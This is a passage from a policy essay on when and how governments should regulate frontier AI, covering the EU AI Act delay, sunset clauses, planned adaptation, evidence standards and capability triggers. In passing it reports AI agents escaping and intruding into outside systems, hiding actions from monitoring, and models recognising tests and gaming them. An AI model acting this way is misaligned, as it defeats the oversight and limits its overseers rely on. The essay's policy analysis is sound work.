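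The EU set a deadline before it knew how anyone would measure compliance, which is close to the definition of a premature rule. But part of the fault lay in the law's design, because legislators could have tied the deadline to the completion of the standards without knowing anything more about AI. The postponement also casts doubt on the idea that a law about uses, roughly what Newsom had wanted for California, is easier to write than one about models.

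The EU was able to postpone the deadline, but only at the last minute. The European Commission proposed the change in November 2025, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties were due. Companies that had prepared on time had already paid for lawyers and system changes, while those that had gambled on a delay saved the money. Companies may therefore find the new deadline of December 2027 less believable than the first. The delay also leaves job applicants and borrowers without the planned protection for another 16 months.

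Even so, Europe corrected its mistake faster than the United States repealed the saccharin label or exempted the suppliers of implant materials. Companies wanted the delay and no agency had begun to enforce the duties, so few people had a stake in keeping the original date. The law that delayed the duties also added a ban, effective 2 December 2026, on AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent.

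The postponement did not change the Act's separate duties for general-purpose models, which matter more for frontier AI. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents, and that campaigners are pressing European leaders to support full enforcement.

### The position in December 2026

American states have mostly chosen to require disclosure. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that the laws in California, New York and Illinois all centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Tam reports in *United States* that New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and that Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028.

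The main federal commitment is voluntary. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord with the White House in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January. No law punishes a company that misses these deadlines.

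Some critics think that improvising like this makes the eventual law harder to write. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (2026), Ramzanali and Lenhart compare such improvising to hasty software patches, each of which makes the next change harder. The comparison does not fit the June order very well, since the government dropped it after 18 days and left little behind. It is more convincing for the markets AI depends on, such as personal data and cloud computing. Congress left these markets largely unregulated for decades, so a law about a few frontier developers would now cover only part of the problem.

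Three federal bills would go much further than the accord. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It is still only a discussion draft, but it is the only one of the three with support from both parties. It would let officials test models before developers use them even internally, the stage at which the agents of 2026 escaped.

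Most of its measures, however, would not apply until 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it in January 2027, the measures would begin in July 2028. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every eight months, as AISI estimated for cyber tasks in 2025, models would then be able to handle tasks almost five times as long as they could when the bill passed. If it doubles every four months, which is closer to more recent estimates, the tasks would be more than 20 times as long. The draft partly allows for this by giving the Commerce Secretary emergency power to halt a model almost immediately.

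## Rules and preparations that keep later choices open

A legislature that is not ready to pass the testing bill can collect information and hire people to help it write a better bill later. Or it can pass a rule now that is easy to undo.

### Radical optionality

*Radical Optionality*, the essay that Winter and Bullock published in April 2026, makes the fullest case for preparing first. Both work at the Institute for Law & AI, and they start from four assumptions:

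- There is a real possibility that developers will build transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
- Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what risks and benefits it will bring, or how society can best capture the benefits while reducing the risks.
- A technology this powerful, with both civilian and military uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
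- Governments take years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they cannot wait until the technology exists.

The fourth assumption distinguishes their position from simply waiting. In the original worked example, parliament can do nothing in period 1 and still make an equally good rule in period 2. If Winter and Bullock are right, a parliament that does nothing will later make a worse rule, or make it too late.

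They accept that governments have often regulated new technologies badly, but they think that people who would leave AI to the market tacitly assume it will never become very powerful. Someone can believe that regulators ruined nuclear energy and still not want private citizens to buy nuclear weapons. If oversight is coming anyway, developers also have an interest in its quality, because an unprepared government is likely to regulate harshly and clumsily once the public becomes alarmed.

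They also reject the strict precautionary principle, under which developers would have to prove a system safe before building it, because it ignores the harm regulation can do. They doubt that restraining developers in democracies would make a catastrophe less likely, since research would continue in authoritarian states, and they argue that powerful AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. They object to writing detailed rules ahead of the technology for a different reason, which is that governments predict badly and find it hard to change course afterwards.

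These objections are more persuasive against a ban than against the testing bill, which would let research continue. Winter and Bullock themselves say that a precautionary principle that weighs the costs of regulation might be compatible with their approach. To choose between optimism and precaution, they rely on the observation that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. This is a fair summary of the past, but people who favour precaution are worried about an exception, and how technologies usually turn out is weak evidence about exceptions.

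Winter and Bullock therefore advise governments to avoid overregulation in the short term while quickly building institutions, information channels and legal powers. They take the radical view that a measure with only a 5 per cent chance of achieving anything would still justify the money many times over. The only serious drawback they see is harm to innovation.

This accounting is hard to defend. A million dollars that a developer spends on compliance is no greater a loss to society than a million dollars of taxes. If a slightly better chance of a good outcome justifies almost any public expense, it also justifies a lot of private expense. If Winter and Bullock replied that slowing AI down would forfeit enormous benefits, the length of the delay would matter, and a binding rule that delayed each release by a week might pass their test.

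### What governments could do now

Most of the measures in the essay give governments better information. Transparency duties require developers to publish it, and reporting duties require them to send it to an agency. Publication lets academics and campaigners check a company's account but can expose trade secrets. An agency can receive more sensitive details if it can keep them safe. Winter and Bullock want both duties, but would leave reporting rules to the federal government because most states could not handle the files securely.

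Both duties preserve the ability to regulate later with some knowledge of the facts. They fail when a company has not looked for a danger and so has nothing to report. For example, the weakness that could have let OpenAI's agents hide hundreds of actions from its monitoring would not have appeared in a report written before anyone found it. Winter and Bullock would add audits, in which outsiders check whether a company's safety plan is adequate and whether the company follows it.

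Employees may know what a report leaves out. California's disclosure law protects only those whose job is to assess, manage or address catastrophic risks. A federal bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would protect anyone at an AI company who tells the government about a substantial and specific danger, even if the company has broken no law. Covering legal conduct matters because a developer could probably release a model that finds thousands of unknown software flaws without breaking any law. Whistleblower protection exposes companies to some frivolous lawsuits and perhaps the loss of some trade secrets, and it achieves little if the office that receives the warning cannot understand it.

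Agencies also need to share what they learn with one another and with allied governments, and developers need to know that competition law allows them to exchange safety information. Sharing avoids duplicated work and helps officials coordinate in an emergency, but it also raises the risk of leaks because more people and agencies have access to secrets.

A flexible definition lets an agency change which models a law covers. Winter and Bullock give California's vetoed SB 1047 as an example of a less flexible one, since it would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. The legislature would have needed a new bill to change that threshold. An earlier draft had a more flexible definition, and the sponsors probably added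 the threshold to reassure small companies that the law would not affect them.

That history shows the drawbacks of flexibility. If an agency can change the definition of a frontier model, a small company cannot be sure that it will stay outside the law, and it may hesitate to invest. The agency also takes over a decision that elected legislators would otherwise make, and the US Supreme Court has recently limited how much of this decision-making Congress can delegate. Even a fairly flexible law can have basic features that are hard to change. The EU's AI Act lets officials adjust which models count as posing systemic risk, but it regulates models rather than companies, so developers are often unsure whether a modified model counts as a new one.

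All of this requires people who understand the models. Winter and Bullock would give the American testing centre a permanent legal basis and more money, support independent testers, and create a reserve of private experts whom officials could call on in an emergency. The obstacle is pay. In a shorter version of the argument for the newsletter AI Frontiers, Bullock (2026) notes that Meta has offered leading researchers packages worth ten figures. A government that hires experts before it needs them will also pay some of them while they have little to do, and the best may leave.

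Two further proposals protect options that governments already have. The first is better security at AI companies, which would stop foreign states from stealing model weights. No domestic rule could control the models after such a theft. The second is that Congress should not cancel state AI laws until it has a federal law to replace them. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such state laws from a budget bill. If the ban had passed, Congress would have found it hard to reverse it or to pass a federal replacement, since only 27 bills became law in 2023.

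Surprisingly, nothing on the list would stop a developer from publishing the weights of a dangerous model, although no other step removes a government's later choices so completely. A short mandatory delay before publication would be a binding rule, which may be why the essay leaves it out. But a strategy of preserving options has as much reason to include such a delay as to include protection against theft.

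### Whether these measures are nearly free

Winter and Bullock say their measures would place only negligible burdens on AI companies. Their best example is a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and officials abandoned after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. The rule would have made companies report their safety test results and how they protected their models' weights. They say compliance would have meant about five companies each sending one email every few months. None of the companies objected to the basic idea, though OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to the details.

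Emailing test results to the government costs developers nothing, but running the tests may be expensive. A rule that covers only results developers already have is cheap to comply with, but it limits officials to what the companies chose to investigate. Requiring new tests would give officials more information at greater expense to the companies. Winter and Bullock concede that audits are more burdensome than reports and that badly designed reporting rules could harm innovation. Published safety plans might also give plaintiffs material for lawsuits.

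The claim that these measures are almost free is roughly right for reports on existing tests and for whistleblower protection, less so for audits, and doubtful for anything that requires new research. But a more expensive measure is still justified if it costs less than the information is worth.

Suppose, in the worked example, that parliament has only a 0.3 chance of learning during period 1 whether the risk is serious. Waiting is then worth 18, slightly less than the 20 from acting now. If a reporting duty that costs 5 raises the chance to 0.6, waiting is worth 36 − 5 = 31, which is better than acting now. People who want to postpone the testing bill therefore have a reason to support a reporting duty, since without one parliament may learn too little to justify the delay.

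### Preparing for a late rule

Preparation can also make the later rule itself better. In the version of the example with entrenchment, a late rule cost 150 and prevented only 80 per cent of the later harm, so acting now and waiting were each worth 20. Suppose parliament spends 5 in period 1 on training testers and on helping hospitals plan how they would switch models. This cuts the cost of the late rule to 110 and raises the harm it prevents to 90 per cent, or 225. Waiting is now worth

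0.4 × (225 − 110) − 5 = 41.

Before subtracting its cost of 5, preparation improves the outcome by 26, with 16 from the lower cost and 10 from the greater effectiveness. It would therefore be worthwhile at any price below 26. With preparation, parliament would also need a probability of about 0.51, rather than 0.4, to justify acting now.

But when the later harm is very large, acting now is still better than waiting, even with preparation. If that harm is 2,500, preparation raises the value of waiting from 740 to 851, but acting now is worth 920. The improved late rule still fails to prevent a tenth of the harm, which in this case is 250.

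This is awkward for Winter and Bullock, who think AI may change society more than the industrial revolution did but still advise against binding rules for now. Their best reply is that the example assumes the early rule would prevent all the harm, when nobody yet knows how to write an early rule that works. If the rule would prevent less than about 93 per cent of the harm, and parliament could not improve it later, preparing and waiting would again be better. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether anyone can write an effective testing law today.

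### Powers used too soon, or never used

Libertarian critics worry that a government with new tools to regulate AI will look for reasons to use them. They argue that an agency full of AI experts has a reason to find work for those experts, and will tend to write reports that justify giving it more power. Bullock admits he cannot promise that no agency will abuse a new power. He and Winter reply that testing, reporting and hiring give officials little power to abuse, and that elected politicians can supervise the agencies. They deliberately leave out any expansion of emergency powers. They think the US Department of War has already misused such powers to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract dispute.

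The US government's withdrawal order of June 2026 supports part of this reply. Existing export controls already gave officials the power to issue the order, but they had no public process for judging whether the flaw justified it and what Anthropic had to fix. With more expertise, they might have issued a narrower order or no order at all.

Supervision by elected politicians is less reassuring, because Winter and Bullock include the White House among the supervisors and their own example of abuse comes from the executive branch. The Supreme Court had just ruled that the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, and one reader of Bullock's article thought this would make it hard to build an expert staff free of politics.

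A legislature can better protect itself by giving new powers an expiry date. If officials misuse a power, its opponents need only refuse to renew it. Kouroutakis (2020) discusses this use of temporary law, among others, in *The Virtues of Sunset Clauses in Relation to Constitutional Authority*. The Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States* describes how American state legislatures threaten to let an agency expire to limit the governor's influence over it.

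People who want stronger rules have the opposite worry, that politicians will prepare for ever. A government that has set up an institute and required some reports can tell voters it has dealt with AI. Britain's asbestos order of 1931 may have had that effect. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that preparation may one day be insufficient, but they don't say how to tell when that happens. They encourage supporters of stricter laws to back the preparatory measures and keep campaigning for more, which assumes that a modest law doesn't use up the political will for a stronger one.

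In the example, suppose an unprepared parliament would certainly make the late rule if the risk proved serious, whereas a prepared one would do so with probability q. Preparing and waiting is then worth 46q − 5, which exceeds the unprepared value of 20 if q is above about 0.54. Preparation would therefore do more harm than good only if it cut the chance of action by nearly half. That much complacency seems unlikely after strong evidence of danger, but it is quite possible when the evidence is ambiguous. The deadlines and criteria that Adner and Levinthal recommend to companies would reduce the risk of complacency here too.

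### Rules that parliament can undo

An early rule is less of a gamble if parliament can cancel it and developers can get much of their money back. Suppose repeal recovers two thirds of the rule's cost when the risk proves slight, because developers have rented their equipment and can move their testers to other work. Acting now is then worth 20 + 0.6 × 66.7 = 60, the same as waiting.

In general, if repeal recovers a share k of the cost, parliament should wait only if

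(1 − p) × (1 − k) × C > p × h₁.

Only the unrecoverable part of the cost is a reason to wait. If two thirds of the cost can be recovered (k = 2/3), the probability needed to justify acting now falls from 2/3 to 0.4.

| Version of the example | Value of acting now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 60 |
| Original, with repeal that recovers two thirds of the cost | 60 | 60 |
| Entrenchment | 20 | 20 |
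| Entrenchment, with preparation | 20 | 41 |

If parliament expects entrenchment, a repealable early rule is the best option, because it is still worth 60, compared with 41 for preparing and waiting. This assumes that parliament will certainly repeal the rule if it proves unnecessary. If the chance of repeal is below about 53 per cent, preparing and waiting is better.

A *sunset clause* makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. In *Temporary Legislation*, Gersen (2007) points out that temporary and permanent laws differ only in what happens if the legislature does nothing. This difference matters because passing a law is much harder than blocking one.

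Laws that expire unless renewed are an old idea. The US Constitution limits army funding to two years at a time, and Alexander Hamilton argued that this would force Congress to reconsider the need for an army and give opponents a regular chance to alert the public. By the 1770s, most colonial legislatures had standing committees to report on the renewal of temporary laws.

A sunset clause can also let a necessary rule expire. Suppose parliament would repeal an unnecessary permanent rule only three times in ten, so that acting now is worth 32. If an unnecessary temporary rule would expire nine times in ten, and parliament always renewed a necessary one, acting now would be worth 56. If parliament fails to renew a necessary rule, the public suffers harm of 250 and developers recover 66.7. The sunset clause is still better than a permanent rule if the chance of that failure is below about a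 third. If the later harm is 2,500, the chance must be below about 2.5 per cent. Sunset clauses therefore suit rules against moderate and doubtful harms much better than rules against catastrophes.

Gersen thinks temporary laws are most useful when the first decision is likely to be wrong. He emphasizes new risks, which often frighten people into demanding more regulation than the danger justifies. Politicians can seldom resist that pressure, and sometimes they should not, because the public may have worried too little before. A temporary law lets them respond without committing the country for decades.

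He also expects companies to be more honest when they know they will have to return to the same legislators in three years. A developer that understated a model's dangers to weaken the testing bill could face a harsher version at renewal. Venture capitalists use a method similar to these renewals when they fund a new company in stages and can stop at each one.

However, a temporary rule can distort the evidence about its own effects. If compliance is expensive and companies expect the rule to lapse, they will do as little as they can. The rule will then look ineffective, and legislators may end it even though a permanent version would have worked. Companies may also overuse a temporary benefit, such as a tax break, which makes it look more effective than it is. Gersen concludes that temporary laws produce better information when legislators are waiting for outside research than when they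 are watching how companies respond. A three-year testing law would therefore work well while legislators wait for better tests, but they would learn little from it about how much developers would invest in safety under a permanent law.

### Why temporary rules persist or lapse

New evidence often has little to do with whether a legislature renews a law. Gersen describes an American tax credit for employers who hired disadvantaged workers, which Congress extended and made permanent despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on hiring. Congress also renewed most of the temporary parts of the PATRIOT Act, the surveillance law it passed after the September 2001 attacks. But it let a ten-year ban on certain assault weapons expire in 2004, an election year, after lobbying by the National Rifle Association. Gersen finds no general pattern. Congress examines some renewals as closely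 as a new law and changes only the expiration date in others.

Kysar (2011) is more pessimistic and argues that sunset clauses do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* explains why the evidence may matter little. Renewal depends on whether certain key legislators can accept the permanent policy that would apply if the temporary one ended. If the testing law expired, developers could again release untested models. A senator with a decisive vote who was content with that would let the law expire even if it had worked well.

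An American AI law with a sunset clause would be at serious risk of lapsing, because renewing it would probably take 60 votes in the Senate again. A government with a secure parliamentary majority could easily renew the same law, and might do so without looking at the evidence. Legislators can also choose an expiry date for reasons unrelated to learning. Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, recount how sunset clauses in the 2017 American tax cuts reduced the projected cost from $2.2 trillion to $1.5 trillion, although critics expected Congress to extend the cuts anyway.

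People sometimes recommend sunset clauses to win over opponents, and earlier research suggested that bills containing them are more likely to pass. Underhill and Ayres tested this by showing 1,639 American adults different versions of a proposed law on drug overdoses or health insurance for the poor. Some versions had no sunset clause, some had an ordinary one, and some had one that made expiry depend on an evaluation. The clauses did not increase support overall. They made liberals more willing to accept conservative laws but had no similar effect on conservatives' willingness to accept liberal ones.

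The participants were members of the public who read short descriptions in late 2019, so legislators bargaining over an AI bill might behave differently. Still, a sponsor who adds a sunset clause to win votes may weaken the law without gaining support.

The quality of the review probably matters more than the date. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy's *Sunset clauses and post-legislative scrutiny* treats reviews as central to whether sunset clauses in pandemic laws worked. Quandt's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* summarises research on American states that found the most consistent gains where the clauses applied to whole agencies. Clauses that applied to individual rules helped only if the legislature examined the rules properly and the rules lapsed unless it acted to keep them. A testing law that expires in three years therefore needs an evaluation budget from the first year,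 since legislators will otherwise have little evidence except the companies' complaints.

### Experiments and delayed starts

A legislature can also limit how widely a rule applies at first. In *Innovation Experimentalism in the Age of the Sharing Economy* (2015), the legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás recommends experimental regulation, in which officials try a temporary rule on a small scale and evaluate it at the end. Her examples come mostly from services such as Uber and Airbnb, for which cities including Portland, Leeds and Manchester had already tried this approach. A failed experiment affects few people, and officials can compare the results with those in a city without the rule.

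Territorial experiments suit taxis and holiday lets better than frontier models, which developers usually release across whole countries at once. Even if a tested model were released in one city and an untested one in the next, the same hackers could attack both cities. Parliament could instead apply the testing bill to a single danger, such as computer intrusion, or only to the next few major releases. It would learn how long the tests take and what they cost, but with so few developers it would learn little about the bill's effect on innovation.

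*The Innovation State* (2015), a related proposal, recommends such experiments when regulators are unsure which rules are best, but not when they are unsure about risks to public health or safety. That limit makes sense if the experiment relaxes an existing protection, as many experiments with taxi rules do. It is less of an obstacle for frontier AI, where a trial of the testing bill would add a new protection.

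Regulators can also experiment with products instead of places, as some do in medicine. *Lessons of the Past* (Oye 2016) describes adaptive licensing, under which regulators approve a drug earlier but only for the patients most likely to benefit. They then collect data on those patients and adjust the label and licence as they learn. A regulator could similarly let a developer release a model to vetted hospitals or security firms before the general public. The method fails if nobody collects the data, because patients or customers then take the early risk without anyone learning from it.

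For technologies that are not yet on the market, Ranchordás suggests a *sunrise clause*, which brings part of a law into force only after a set date and once certain conditions hold. Innovators can design for the law's requirements in advance, and legislators avoid imposing duties before anyone can meet them. If the EU had tied its duties for high-risk AI to the completion of technical standards, it would not have needed another law to postpone them. However, companies that help write the standards could then delay the duties by working slowly.

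### Planned adaptation

A government can also promise to revisit a rule without letting it expire. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) looked for American programmes that regularly updated their rules and found that governments often make such promises but rarely keep them. They defined *planned adaptation* as a prior commitment to re-examine a policy from the beginning, combined with a systematic effort to gather new evidence for that review.

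The researchers found 32 initiatives that claimed to review existing rules, mostly in health, safety and the environment, but only five met the definition. More than half of the 32 had never really happened or had changed nothing of substance. Six of these were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that anyone had kept them. In some other cases, officials changed rules without gathering evidence. The road safety agency carefully studied the effects of its past rules but apparently did not use the results to change them.

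| Programme that qualified | What prompts a review |
|---|---|
| Air quality standards | A legal duty to review every five years |
| Aircraft safety | Each accident, and some near misses |
| Drug safety | Reports of side effects after approval |
| Human nutrition guidelines | New science, when agencies provide the money |
| Animal nutrition guidelines | New science, when sponsors provide the money |

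McCray and colleagues searched informally and included only initiatives that claimed to review rules, so five out of 32 is not an estimate of how often American rules adapt. The share among all rules is probably lower. Some of the five were also weak. Drug regulators relied on busy doctors to suspect and report harm from their own prescriptions, and both nutrition programmes had lost their regular funding.

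The US air quality programme shows what planned adaptation can achieve. The Environmental Protection Agency first regulated visible soot. Research then linked illness more closely to smaller particles, so the agency changed the standard to cover particles under 10 micrometres across and later added limits for those under 2.5. Congress paid for ten years of research to inform the coming reviews. McCray and colleagues think the prospect of a review encourages such research, because nobody funds studies of a question that the government regards as settled. However, the agency often missed its five-year deadlines and began several reviews only after opponents sued.

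Aviation safety is a better model for frontier AI than reviews on a fixed schedule, because accidents trigger its investigations. Even if officials kept to a five-year cycle, they would be reviewing rules written for models that developers had long since replaced. The National Transportation Safety Board has investigators ready to examine every civil aviation accident, and authorities have carried out more than 80 per cent of its recommendations across all forms of transport. A similar body could have investigated the 2026 intrusions by AI agents, when outside reviewers depended on OpenAI for access.

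Congress made the Board fully independent in 1975, after cargo doors failed on some DC-10 airliners and critics accused the aviation regulator of resisting the Board's advice. All five programmes similarly separate the people who assess the evidence from those who decide whether to change the rule. This protects the evidence from officials who would rather not admit a mistake, but it also means the investigators cannot make anyone act, so their findings may go unused, as the road safety studies apparently did.

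Agencies have reasonable grounds to dislike planned adaptation. Companies may delay complying with a rule that might soon change, a regulator that keeps changing its mind looks weak, and reviews take money from new work. McCray and colleagues speculate that companies often prefer a poor but stable rule to one that upsets their plans, and that public-interest groups fear being outspent each time a rule is reopened. The researchers found no agency that had promoted the idea enthusiastically. Congress or another outside body had to impose it, so parliament would need to write the reviews, the research money and an independent investigator into the testing bill itself.

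## How much evidence should trigger binding rules

Parliament gains from postponing the testing bill only if it will pass the bill once it has learned enough. It therefore has to decide how much evidence is enough, and agreeing on that threshold will be easier before anyone knows whom it will hurt.

### The evidence dilemma

Writers on AI policy call this difficulty the *evidence dilemma*. The name comes from the International AI Safety Report, a series that governments set up after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

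The 2025 edition warned that early measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary. The 2026 edition adds that they might become entrenched. Entrenchment makes a mistake more serious, because a useless rule that stays in force continues to cost money and may take the place of a better one.

The evidence has also changed since 2025. Bengio and colleagues find that testing before release has become less reliable, because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test. Several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, although nobody had shown that they would. A legislature has to decide whether binding rules should apply when a developer cannot show that a model is safe, or only once someone has shown that it is dangerous. The Report makes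 no policy recommendations, including on this choice.

### The dispute over standards of evidence

In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani et al. (2024) argue that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policy. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a high standard can prevent the evidence from appearing.

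They point out that the available evidence is a biased sample. Researchers prefer effects that are easy to measure, and an accident that has never happened leaves no data. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew safely nine times before the flight that destroyed it. Companies also choose what to reveal. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Lawyers advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because an opponent could use the document in court. A government that waits for evidence may therefore be relying on reports that companies have good reason not to write.

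Casper and colleagues also compare today's calls for evidence with the tobacco industry's. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on smoking without reasonably positive evidence. The calls are similar, but that proves little, because people also talk this way when they are right to ask for more evidence. For example, it would have been right to ask for more evidence before acting on swine flu in 1976.

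Casper and colleagues' best argument distinguishes two kinds of rule. *Substantive* regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, and *process* regulation limits how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that poor understanding can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because process rules help people understand more.

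They list 15 measures of this kind, including a register of frontier systems, outside risk assessments, monitoring after release and reports of serious incidents. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine by February 2025 and the United States only one, a government testing institute.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom requested after vetoing SB 1047, recommends much the same. It starts from the evidence dilemma and proposes to fill gaps in the evidence through public transparency, access for outside researchers and adverse-event reporting. Other supporters of evidence-based policy now also want governments to encourage testing before release and to protect researchers who probe models in good faith. Many developers' terms of service forbid the methods these researchers need.

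The two camps agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani and Casper worked together on the 2026 safety report. Both camps want governments to start producing evidence now, and both accept that ignorance is a reason to hesitate over an expensive rule. The worked example supports the second point, because a rule with a lower sunk cost needs less evidence to justify it.

They disagree about what to do when good evidence does not arrive. Supporters of a high standard want proof of *marginal risk*, the harm that AI adds to what people could already do with, say, a search engine. This is the right thing to measure, since a rule on AI cannot prevent harm that people could do without it. But the laboratory trial with novices was designed to measure marginal risk, and its results did not settle whether the models helped. Under a high standard, a result like that keeps the testing bill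 from becoming law. Casper and colleagues would respond by requiring more research, but they do not say when parliament should stop asking for research and pass a binding rule.

The line between process and substance is also less clear than they suggest. A duty to run a test governs how a developer works, but if the test takes six months, it delays a release just as a temporary ban would. The testing bill contains both kinds of rule, since developers would have to run tests and satisfy a regulator with the results. Parliament could bring the first duty into force now and hold back the second until an agreed event occurs.

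### Kinds of trigger

A *trigger* is a condition that legislators fix in advance and that brings a stricter rule into force when it is met. People who disagree about how likely a danger is can still agree on what to do if it appears. Those who expect the danger soon can expect protection soon as well, while those who think it will never come expect to pay for little more than the tests that check for it.

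| Trigger | Example | Rule it brings into force | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Testers find that a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon | No release until the safeguards hold | The test may be wrong |
| Incident | An AI agent breaks into an outside organisation's systems | Tests before a developer uses a model internally | Some harm has already happened |
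| Date | 1 January 2029 | The whole testing bill, unless parliament cancels it | The rule arrives whether or not anyone needs it |

The wording of an incident trigger determines which near misses count. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the economic damage was small, so a trigger set at $500 million of damage, the figure in SB 1047, would not have fired. A trigger set at unauthorised access to an outside system would have brought in the stricter rule that month, but it might also fire when an agent reads one badly protected file.

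### Karnofsky's if-then commitments

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives the fullest description of a capability trigger. An *if-then commitment* is a developer's promise to have certain protections in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay its work if they are not. Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023. He discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

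In his example, the *tripwire* is the ability to advise someone who wants to build a chemical or biological weapon. He imagines a person with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. A model crosses the tripwire if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 per cent, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

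The developer may then release the model only in a form that reliably prevents a determined user from getting such advice, and must store it securely enough that terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot do this must not release the model or even keep it.

Nobody can test the tripwire directly, because that would mean helping people build weapons. Karnofsky describes several substitutes:

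- Novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks that resemble the hard steps, with and without the model.
- A human expert plays the part of a future model, which shows where advice helps most.
- The model answers written questions on biology or chemistry.

The written test is the cheapest and most common. It is easier than the real task, so a model that fails it is probably far from the tripwire, but a pass shows very little. Models surpassed human specialists on AISI's written biology questions in early 2024. Since then, testers have needed the slower laboratory trials, because written tests can no longer show that a model is probably far from the tripwire.

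Because the tests are approximate, Karnofsky adds a *buffer* by making the protections compulsory when tests suggest that the model is near the tripwire, without waiting for proof that it has crossed it. A team of specialists checks the protections by trying to get dangerous help from the model, and approves them only if those attempts fail.

This last condition is stricter than it looks, because by December 2025 AISI had bypassed the safeguards of every system it had tested. People who support the condition and expect the danger to appear soon are accepting something close to a ban, unless safeguards improve first.

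Karnofsky thought regulators might be able to build on tested commitments after roughly two years, which would have been about now, but progress has been slower. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, though most of these efforts remain voluntary. Karnofsky also says the method suits sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up from many small events. For example, a tripwire for the effect of chatbots on children's learning would be hard to define.

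### False alarms and missed alarms

The worked example shows how good a test must be. Suppose parliament passes a law now under which the testing bill takes effect in period 2 only if a test raises an alarm. Let t be the chance of an alarm if the risk is serious and f the chance of one if it is harmless. The law is worth

0.4 × t × (250 − 100) − 0.6 × f × 100 = 60 × (t − f).

Acting now is worth 20, so the trigger is better only if t exceeds f by more than a third. The table compares a strict test, which rarely raises a false alarm, with a cautious test with a large buffer. It also includes a fixed date, when the rule takes effect in every case.

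| Policy | Alarm if serious | Alarm if harmless | Value if later harm is 250 | Value if later harm is 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict test | 70% | 5% | 39 | 669 |
| Cautious test | 95% | 40% | 33 | 888 |
| Fixed date | 100% | 100% | 0 | 900 |
| Act now | | | 20 | 920 |

The strict test is best and the fixed date is worthless if the harm is moderate, but this ranking reverses if the harm is very large, because a missed alarm then does far more damage than an unnecessary rule. A buffer is worth having only if the later harm is large, and if that harm is large enough, parliament should stop relying on the test.

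Even if the strict test raises no alarm, the probability that the risk is serious only falls from 0.4 to about 0.17. If the later harm is 250, parliament can reasonably drop the bill. But if it is 2,500, the rule is still worth about 335, so parliament should pass it without a trigger. The law should therefore require the government to act when there is a trigger, but never forbid it from acting without one.

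### Who measures, and what happens when the measure fails

Developers know their models best, but a tripwire gives them a reason not to test thoroughly. A developer that designs a lenient test for its own model will see few alarms of either kind. Karnofsky expects the method to work in the long run only with qualified outside auditors and regulation to back it. Auditors whom the developer pays and can replace have a similar but weaker incentive to avoid raising alarms, so a public body should at least choose them.

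Tests can also become invalid over time. METR's tasks can no longer measure the longest time horizons, and a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. Outsiders cannot tell whether a good result means that the model is safe or that the test no longer works. A law therefore needs to specify whether the stricter rule applies when no valid test exists.

In the worked example, applying the rule to everyone and applying it to no one both have a net value of zero, so the two defaults are equally good. If the later harm is 2,500, applying the rule to everyone is worth 900. For the gravest risks, then, a test that stops working should be treated as if it had raised the alarm. This would also give developers a reason to help repair the test, whereas under the opposite default they would gain from its failure.

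However, Karnofsky warns that nobody will ever be able to completely rule out dangerous capabilities in a model. If any doubt counted as a failed measurement, the strict rule would apply for ever. Parliament could let remaining doubt trigger lighter measures, such as better security and monitoring, and ban release only if a test finds a dangerous capability or independent experts have declared the test invalid.

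### Why a legislature may not honour a trigger

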